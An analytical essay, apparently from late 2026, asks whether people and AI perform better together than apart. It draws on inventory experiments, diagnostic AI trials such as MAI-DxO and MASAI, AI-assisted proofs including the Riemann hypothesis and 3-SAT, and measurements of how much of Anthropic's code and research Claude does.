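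Players could also read the model's reasons before deciding, and they saw the resulting sales and stock after every period. Berger and colleagues associate both features with better teams, but the experiment didn't vary either, so it cannot show how much they mattered.

A higher team average can look like complementarity even when no person and AI did better together than the better of the two did alone. Suppose one person scores 40 alone, another scores 60, and the AI scores 50. If the first person copies the AI and the second ignores it, the team average is 55, compared with 50 for people alone and 50 for the AI, although each team only matched its better member.

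The researchers could not observe the same person playing the same game both with and without the model, so they compared groups. For each person who played without the model, the researchers took the higher of that person's score and the model's. They then looked for the score at which these results differed most from the team results. If 70 percent of the first group's results were at or below some score but only 40 percent of the teams' were, at least 30 percent of people must have gained from working with the model. This method gave minimum shares of 60, 30 and 36 percent in the three games. The smaller figures may be too high, because each group had only about 20 people, and the largest gap between two groups that small can be sizeable by chance.

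The average individual gain also varied, from clearly positive in the first game (0.048) to uncertain in the third (0.022) and slightly negative in the second (−0.012). The model was especially strong in the second game, the one with the blazer, so people had less room to improve on it. A good overall result can therefore include cases in which the person should have left the decision to the AI.

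The score depended heavily on how people took part. When they only gave the model guidance every four periods, the score was 0.07 lower than when they made each decision themselves, and no better than when the model worked alone. The researchers think a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow or even reverse this gap. For now, the result supports using an AI that advises a person rather than one that acts for itself and occasionally asks for guidance.

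## Medical diagnosis: doctors with and without AI

Doctors who use AI for diagnosis mostly treat it as an adviser and make the final decision themselves, as the most successful players in the inventory experiment did. Many medical studies cannot show whether this makes the best use of both doctor and AI, because they leave out one of the three conditions that need comparing (doctors alone, AI alone, and doctors with AI).

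The table compares three prominent studies. In 2024, Goh and colleagues tested whether access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 improved doctors' reasoning about written cases. In January 2026, a Swedish group published the main results of a trial in which radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. In October 2026, Microsoft reported how its diagnostic system MAI-DxO compared with doctors on two sets of simulated patients.

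| Study | Score | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Swedish mammography trial | Cancers found at screening | 73.8% | Not tested | 80.5% |
| MAI-DxO, very hard cases | Correct diagnoses | 36% | 83% | None reported |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | Correct diagnoses | 47% | 80% | None reported |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. Of the studies it covers, only the GPT-4 trial can test for complementarity, and it found none. Doctors with GPT-4 scored two points higher than doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.60). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors using it.

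The doctors could therefore have done better by relying more on GPT-4. They may not have asked it the right questions, or they may have given its answers too little weight, as people did in the ChatBench data. GPT-4 is now old, but the trial is still a good reason not to infer a team's score from the AI's own score.

Sánchez found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which a doctor must work out what is wrong from scattered information instead of looking for one known disease. However, the review excluded preprints, and only one person selected the studies.

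### MAI-DxO and its simulated patients

Microsoft wanted a more realistic test than a written case with all the facts laid out. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations:

1. The doctor or AI reads a summary of two or three sentences.
2. They ask questions or order specific tests. A language model with the full case file answers only what they asked. If the file lacks a test result, the model invents one that fits the rest of the case.
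3. They commit to one diagnosis.
4. Another language model grades it from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

The simulation also estimates what the tests would have cost and adds $300 for each visit.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth tracks the cost, and a fifth checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, then confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795.

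In the 2025 study, MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85.5 percent of the cases correctly, while 21 doctors averaged 20 percent. Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the doctors might have found the published cases.

Microsoft relaxed this rule for the later study, published in *Science* and announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors got 22 percent of the hard cases right without references and 36 percent with textbooks and online sources. MAI-DxO got 83 percent, so access to references closed almost a quarter of the gap between the doctors and the system.

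The choice of doctors also affected the result. All 21 in the first study were generalists, who might refer such patients to a specialist, and EconoTimes notes that the *Science* study did not include specialist teams. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is one doctor or a hospital team. They also acknowledge that all the patients in the hard cases were ill, so the test cannot measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy patient.

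Nori and colleagues did not pair any doctors with MAI-DxO, though doing so would have been fairly easy because the doctors already worked in a chat window that could have displayed its suggestions. News reports of the *Science* study don't mention any pairing of doctors with AI either.

Microsoft measured what its panel of five simulated doctors added to various language models, but it has not reported what a real doctor adds. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that GPT-5 alone scored 78.9 percent on the hard cases. The panel added about four points and reduced the estimated cost by about $3,000 per case. It raised the newer GPT-5.5 from 72 percent to almost 87 percent on the hard cases. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85 percent with or without the panel.

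The simulation also took away doctors' advantage of being able to observe the patient. At a bedside, a doctor might notice that a patient is struggling to breathe or hesitates before answering. In Microsoft's test, the doctor and the AI get the same written findings when they ask the same questions. The cases still begin with a summary, although Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older tests because "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

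### The role Microsoft gives to doctors

King and Nori (2025) announced Microsoft's first results in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, where they said the company's clinicians saw AI as "a complement to doctors and other health professionals." They argued that doctors' roles are "much broader than simply making a diagnosis," because doctors must also deal with ambiguity and build trust with patients and families.

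This claim is about dividing up care, with AI helping to diagnose and people doing much of the rest. It does not imply that a doctor would improve MAI-DxO's diagnoses, and the scores on the hard cases give little reason to expect that. To improve on a system that is right on 83 percent of cases, a doctor who is right on 36 percent would have to be very selective about overriding it. King and Nori may be right about the rest of a doctor's work, but their study did not test it.

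By October 2026, Microsoft was aiming to do more of that work with AI. According to Сизов, the company defined medical superintelligence as the ability to outperform the best human-led health systems in both medical reasoning and coordination at every stage of care. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, still described the planned products as support for clinicians' decisions.

Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will again compare doctors with the AI. Patients will receive their usual care, those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. Keeping the two separate makes sense in a first hospital trial, because it protects patients from the system's mistakes and shows how well each performs alone. A later trial could add the missing test of doctors working with the AI, by showing some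 of them its recommendations after they have formed their own opinions.

Some clinicians object to testing AI against doctors. Responding to Microsoft's first announcement, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) argued in *AI vs doctors* that the goal should be technology that makes "good doctors even better." A study cannot show this kind of augmentation unless it tests doctors working with AI. But comparing AI with doctors still matters to patients, who might have good reason to want MAI-DxO's own answer even if AI had made their doctors much better.

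### The Swedish mammography trial

In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists did work with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is the standard procedure. In the other group, the AI first estimated each woman's risk and then helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low- and medium-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

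The researchers followed the women to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found:

- sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
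| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, and Sánchez reports the same figure for the whole trial. Radiologists using AI also found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

The benefit to patients is less certain. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of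 such harmless cancers, or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI shows augmentation but cannot show complementarity, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. On its own, the AI might have found more cancers, or it might have raised many more false alarms. The trial also included some automation, as the AI decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist and in effect replaced that radiologist for the rest.

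### Mammography AI without a radiologist

Other studies have tested AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports results for Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. Over 39 months of follow-up, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. The AI cleared 94.3 percent of healthy women, while the radiologist cleared 95.2 percent. For every 1,000 women, the AI found about two more cancers than the radiologist and raised about nine more false alarms.

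The researchers also simulated replacing the second radiologist with the AI, which cut reading time by 32 percent and raised detection by 17.7 percent. These figures compare the AI with one radiologist, and the radiologist-AI pair with the usual two radiologists, but they do not compare the pair with the AI alone.

Radiologists' measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers take it from an experiment or from actual screening. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of 16 studies. In that review, AI did better than radiologists who read mammograms for an experiment, but about as well as radiologists had done in actual screening programmes. An experiment can therefore make AI look better than radiologists when the two would perform about equally in a clinic.

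Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, used the AI as an independent third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a discussion meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this method did better than conventional reading. The radiologists could not copy the AI's errors on their first reading. However, the method adds a reader, whereas MASAI saved one on most examinations.

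*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests that mammography AI may be near the highest accuracy it can reach on its own, and that the remaining challenge may be combining it with radiologists. Several systems have reached almost the same accuracy on Norwegian data. The newest version of one system gave its highest risk score to more of the cancers that screening had found, but to no more of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If the AI has stopped improving, a radiologist who improves on its results now could stay useful for longer. But some interval cancers may be invisible on the earlier mammogram, so a radiologist could not find them there either.

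### Wrong advice and lost skill

The MASAI trial improved the team's performance by changing how mammograms were assigned to readers. Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to keep them from following its errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a language model's wrong advice. In a separate mammography experiment, radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

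The feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend can be slow in cancer screening, because a radiologist who wrongly accepts the AI's all-clear may not learn of the cancer for up to two years.

Using AI might also make doctors worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called adenomas, which can become cancer. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients when AI pointed out possible growths, compared with 40.4 percent without AI. But another study found that the rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after doctors began using AI routinely. Because this study only compared the periods before and after, something else may have caused the fall, and Sánchez treats the study as weak evidence.

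If the effect is real, it makes augmentation harder to measure. Suppose doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate falls from 28 to 22 percent after they start using AI, and their rate with AI is 35 percent. Comparing the two current rates gives a gain of 13 points, although the doctors are only seven points better than they were before they had AI.

### What diagnostic accuracy leaves out

Doctors also examine patients, explain what is wrong, obtain consent to treatment and answer for errors, so a low score for diagnosis is not enough reason to remove them. But only some of these tasks could make the diagnosis more accurate.

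Doctors could contribute to an AI's diagnosis by examining the patient. If a doctor feels a lump that no scan has recorded, the AI lacks that information until someone enters it. A trial could measure the benefit by comparing the AI's diagnoses from the medical record with and without the doctor's findings. But a nurse with less training might be able to supply the same findings.

A doctor who did not contribute to a diagnosis could still explain it and obtain consent, provided they understood it well enough to answer the patient's questions. Treatment also depends on what the patient wants, so two equally accurate diagnosticians could treat patients very differently. Sánchez suggests that people can draw out preferences that patients have not stated, but calls this a hypothesis. Nori and colleagues concede that their simulation ignored patients' discomfort, the risks of tests and the time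 spent waiting for results.

One argument for keeping doctors involved in diagnosis is that a patient harmed by a mistake needs someone to hold accountable. Sánchez contrasts an identifiable, licensed clinician with an AI system, where responsibility is spread among developers, hospitals and users. This may justify keeping a doctor even if the doctor doesn't make diagnoses more accurate.

But it is fair to hold doctors responsible for an AI's errors only if they have enough time, information and skill to catch them. Fear of blame could also lead doctors to reject good advice from the AI, which would make the team less accurate.

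A specialist does not always have to check each case for someone to be responsible for the diagnosis. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist reviewing its results. It detected 87.2 percent of those with the condition and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. Both results met the targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration. A clinic or developer could agree to take responsibility for such a system's errors, although this is easier to arrange for one disease than for everything a patient might have.

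To test King and Nori's broader claim about doctors, researchers would need to compare patients cared for by doctors using AI with patients cared for by AI alone. They would have to record whether the diagnosis was right and whether the patients understood their options, received treatment they wanted and recovered.

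## Mathematics and theoretical science: what the human contributed

In February 2025, Google introduced an AI system for researchers called the AI co-scientist, a name that implies partnership. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) presents it as a way "to augment" how scientists form and test hypotheses.

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal and the evidence so far. Agents built on Gemini, Google's language model, propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and rewrite the better ones. People then test the hypotheses in the laboratory. In one project, Co-Scientist helped identify existing drugs and drug combinations that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and experiments on cells supported the suggestions.

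People had to run those experiments, but that does not show that they improved the hypotheses. In Google's automated tests, the hypotheses improved when the system used more computing power, which is a result about the AI alone. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a broader discovery.

Google's later tool AlphaEvolve gives mathematicians a narrower job. They write a program that scores candidate solutions, and the AI keeps rewriting its own code to raise the score. For packing circles into a square, the scoring program might reject overlaps and add up the radii. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) points out that other systems need only a description of the problem in words. The most famous results of 2026 came from general-purpose models, and people's contribution ranged from guiding the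 approach to almost nothing.

### Who did what in 2026

The table uses the accounts that the people and companies involved have given.

| Result | Source of the main ideas | Human steering |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician and Claude | Substantial, until near the end |
| Navier–Stokes equations | AI agents, though a mathematician disputes this | Staff chose where to put the agents and shared findings between groups |
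| 3-SAT | Claude | None for the core algorithm |
| Minimum spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra | Minimal |
| Elliptic-curve ranks | A human technique from 2006 | Not reported |

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of the announcement. Alpöge writes that he directed the two of them to combine two ideas from a simplified "toy" problem and guided them to the right setting for the real one, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

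He gives one example. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis for a different number system, using functions that equal zero repeatedly at the same point. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs."

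By this account, Alpöge chose the problem and supplied the starting analogy, while Claude provided much of the technical knowledge and at least one startling idea. Alpöge also says he had little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof needed.

Anthropic describes a much smaller human part in its work on 3-SAT. This problem asks whether some setting of *n* on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), that no algorithm can escape this kind of growth:

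- the hypothesis: for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(c × n) steps
- the new algorithm: about 2^(k × n × log log n ÷ √(log n)) steps, where k is a constant

As *n* grows, log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below c × n no matter how small c is, and the hypothesis is false. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", after writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). Staff then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found an algorithm the same day. The success was therefore not limited to one model.

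The human contribution to academic papers also varies widely. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

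Other researchers in the same field did more of the work themselves. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), which presents a related algorithm for parallel computers, reports that its ideas were developed "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". In *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning-tree result, the models helped with some of the proofs and the writing.

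The records for elliptic curves depended on an older human idea. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of whole-number and fractional solutions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). Once Elkies had published the technique, anyone's AI could use it without him. The records are therefore much stronger evidence that AI benefited from human mathematics than that it benefited from a human partner.

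### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem about them asks, roughly, whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed. OpenAI announced on 8 September that it can, provided a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents that found the proof as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the steps:

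1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had fallen, staff set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. They gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents.
2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.
3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution.
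4. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group, and passed these on to other groups.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the start.

None of these steps required staff to supply an idea for the proof. They acted as research directors, deciding which problem deserved more effort and who should hear about whose results, and Codex did some of that work too. Staff could also spend "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

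The night before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University made public a result on the Euler equations that he and Alpöge had found with help from several language models. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said the model had solved its own Euler problem in a totally different way. But the magazine notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's.

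OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

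A third possible source for the method is published research, which OpenAI's agents could read in a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing similar breakdowns with rougher outside forces. If the agents found the approach in published papers, the human contribution was essential but, as with Elkies's technique, they needed no human partner to use it. If the method came from Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work, OpenAI's account leaves out two people who helped to solve the problem.

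Buckmaster also says that OpenAI first told him the proof had needed very little human input, and that he learned only on a later call that a team had worked on it. Both descriptions may seem fair to the people who gave them, since choosing targets and moving agents around can count as either management or mathematics.

Some mathematicians considered the outside force a loophole. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof without it, again with heavy use of AI, as Terence Tao reported on his blog that month.

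### What the accounts can prove

The 3-SAT result is the strongest evidence for automation among these cases. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, this one success shows that a model can find an important algorithm without a person's help, but not how often a model can do this or whether it would have found the algorithm sooner with a good theorist's help.

The Riemann proof is harder to interpret because nobody has reported giving the same version of Claude the same computing power and time without Alpöge. The closest comparisons are two earlier attempts. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis and offered little beyond encouragement. Anthropic reports that Claude could not prove it but found a new result on the same subject along the way. In September, OpenAI's agents worked on the open Millennium problems, including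 the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI announced no proof of it.

AI failed twice without Alpöge and succeeded with him, which is some evidence that he mattered. But the Claude that failed was probably an earlier version, and OpenAI moved its agents elsewhere within days. The summer result also shows that Claude could produce original mathematics without expert guidance. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

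The accounts also come from people with something to gain. "No human input" is good advertising for a company that sells models, while a mathematician's reputation depends on having had the ideas. Khanna, Putterman and Song's statement is more credible because they gave away credit they might have claimed. Alpöge has interests on both sides, since he works for Anthropic but also has a personal stake in one of the most famous proofs in history. The accounts may also contain errors of memory. Alpöge says the timeline he published was a rough one that Claude had compiled, and that he may need to correct parts of it.

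Disclosure rules help only a little. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors how much AI they used. *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (Gasarch, 2026) lists possible disclosures, ranging from AI proofreading to AI supplying both the questions and the answers. Gasarch understands that no disclosure will count against a paper, which removes a reason to lie, but he does not see how anyone will use the information.

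A group of mathematicians surveyed their colleagues, received over 600 replies and asked the labs for much more disclosure in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). For each result, they want the lab to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. A lab that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and report how many of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. The failures matter most for judging complementarity, because they would show where AI alone gets stuck and a person might help.

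A lab could run the three-arm test described earlier on a set of unsolved problems, randomly assigning each problem to an arm. Rerunning solved problems would be less useful, since a newer model might have been trained on the solutions.

### Checking as the remaining human task

In most of these cases people at least checked the result, but computers now do much of the checking too. The Riemann proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a program to verify every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running four checks on university servers with the help of Claude Code. By the next day, all 175,187 files had passed, and a second, independently written checking program had found no errors.

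No mathematician could read 17 million lines, and people miss errors in much shorter proofs. According to Novaknown, a serious mistake in László Babai's celebrated algorithm for comparing networks went unnoticed for 14 months until Harald Helfgott found it.

Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one its author announced. Suppose a file defines a "prime" as any whole number above 1. A program could then prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The theorem would look like the twin prime conjecture, a famous open problem, but the proof would have nothing to do with real primes. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Rubinstein did this for the Riemann hypothesis and published an explanation of why the five theorems in the file mean what they should.

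For 3-SAT, Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with its paper. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read Anthropic's and OpenAI's formal statements by hand. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Busnello didn't have to find the algorithm or follow its proof, so his task was much smaller than refereeing used to be. Such checking helps people trust the result, but improves it only if the checker finds a mistake.

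Checking by hand is still necessary where no program like Lean is available, but experts may not be good at it. Chandra and colleagues, in *TheoPhysEval* (2026), gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished, well-defined calculations in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

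If a physicist would get 45 of the 50 problems right and the model 49, with independent errors, then on average only the model would be right on 4.9 problems and only the physicist on 0.9. A physicist who treated every disagreement as the model's mistake would be wrong more than five times as often as right. Disagreements are still worth investigating because they reveal errors on either side, and the researchers found the faults in their own solutions this way. But they did not test physicists working with the model, so the 49 out of 50 is a score for AI alone.

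### Explaining proofs and choosing questions

Fast verification has left a backlog of proofs that people do not understand. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper appears on the repository Hexagon with the label "Human understanding: some parts". Alpöge says he released a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, and he intends to spend time understanding and explaining it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with three AI models, but the version of 22 November still relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove outright. A Lean version of only 76,000 lines appeared within five days of the original release, so the proof may become much easier to study.

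In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a new graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When he presented it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing." Lean leaves mathematicians in a similar position, able to trust a proof without knowing why it works.

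People have been quick to contribute here. Within two days of the ETH announcements, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs aimed at simplicity instead of the fastest running time. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. AI can help with this too. Fortnow thinks Claude writes up proofs better than the unreleased OpenAI model, though it may be worse at finding them.

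On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. Seven mathematicians set up a forum where colleagues could share partial observations about them. The forum's announcement, MathHelm (2026), states that mathematicians "have no obligation to check AI-generated papers." *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* asks the labs to pay for the work of understanding their results but not to direct it. It also states a preference for labs to stop testing advanced problems on private models.

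These mathematicians value human understanding for its own sake, so they would have a reason to keep people in mathematics even if people never improved another proof. This argument is separate from complementarity, and no score for correct theorems can refute it. Understanding may also have practical value if it leads mathematicians to better questions, but the accounts above do not test that.

Credit is harder to preserve. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) proposes subtracting from a paper everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. The rule resembles a comparison with the AI-alone baseline. Awkwardly, the same paper would earn its author less credit each time the tools improved. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) asks who has contributed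 what when one person chooses the problem, writes the prompts and selects the final argument, and an AI writes the mathematics.

The evidence from 2026 only modestly supports the plausible idea that choosing the problem is the safest human role. OpenAI picked its targets from a famous list after hearing a rumour. Claude's summer result answered a question its user had not asked. Dolores-Cuenca imagines a group training one system to recognise important mathematical questions and passing them in bulk to another that tries to answer them. Even with a low success rate, the group could produce many papers answering questions nobody had wanted answered.

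Mathematicians also use famous questions to decide what to work on. Tao called the Millennium problems "lighthouses" that attract human effort, according to Smithsonian Magazine. As a student, Alpöge planned to attempt the Riemann hypothesis decades later and tried to learn any tools he might need. He described solving it as the loss of "a principal guiding light." To find out whether people still choose better questions than AI does, researchers could ask experts to rate questions from both without telling them the source of each. The ratings would be provisional, since it can take decades to learn whether a mathematical question was good.

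## Programming and research inside the AI labs

AI labs can divide their own work between people and AI however they like. They get the newest models first, their staff know how to use them, and competition gives them a strong reason to hand over any task a model can do well. The tasks they still leave to people are therefore useful evidence of where people help, although labs may also keep people on a task out of caution, habit or a wish to stay in control.

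### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026, according to a company securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers now spend less time writing code and more time directing Claude and reviewing its work.

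The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes depends on what counts as code. The Decoder reported in mid-2026 that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's production code, and that its leaders estimated over 90 percent with scripts included. Insiders' impressions have also exceeded the count. In January, Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026).

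Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. But every session involved a person, so the study can't show how well Claude would have planned the same work alone.

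### How Anthropic rated who "led"

Writing code is only part of building an AI model. Staff also choose experiments, prepare data, interpret results and decide what to try next. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of all this research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company got this number:

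1. From work records, Slack messages and other documents, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks that its staff and AI agents had worked on in July.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow.
3. Claude investigated how the tasks in these categories were carried out and how much AI took part.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

The rating scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that had rated its own list of over sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5. The scale runs from level 0, where AI takes no part, to level 5, where no person is involved. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, which seems to be what Anthropic means by "led". None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Over 90 percent was at least collaborative, so Claude collaborated without leading in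 roughly two thirds of the work.

Claude thus rated its own role. It also writes much of the record on which the rating is based, which may make its part look larger, and it might miss a decision that two researchers reached over lunch. Anthropic could check the rating by asking the staff who did a sample of the tasks to rate them without seeing Claude's answer. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. That would help because, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

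Even a perfectly accurate rating would show only how much people took part, not why. A researcher might share a task with Claude because the two do it better together, or because nobody has yet trusted Claude to do it alone. The control systems that Licklider described were ambiguous in the same way.

### More code than software

Measuring whether AI speeds up programmers has been difficult. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The AI tools in that trial are long out of date, but the result is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

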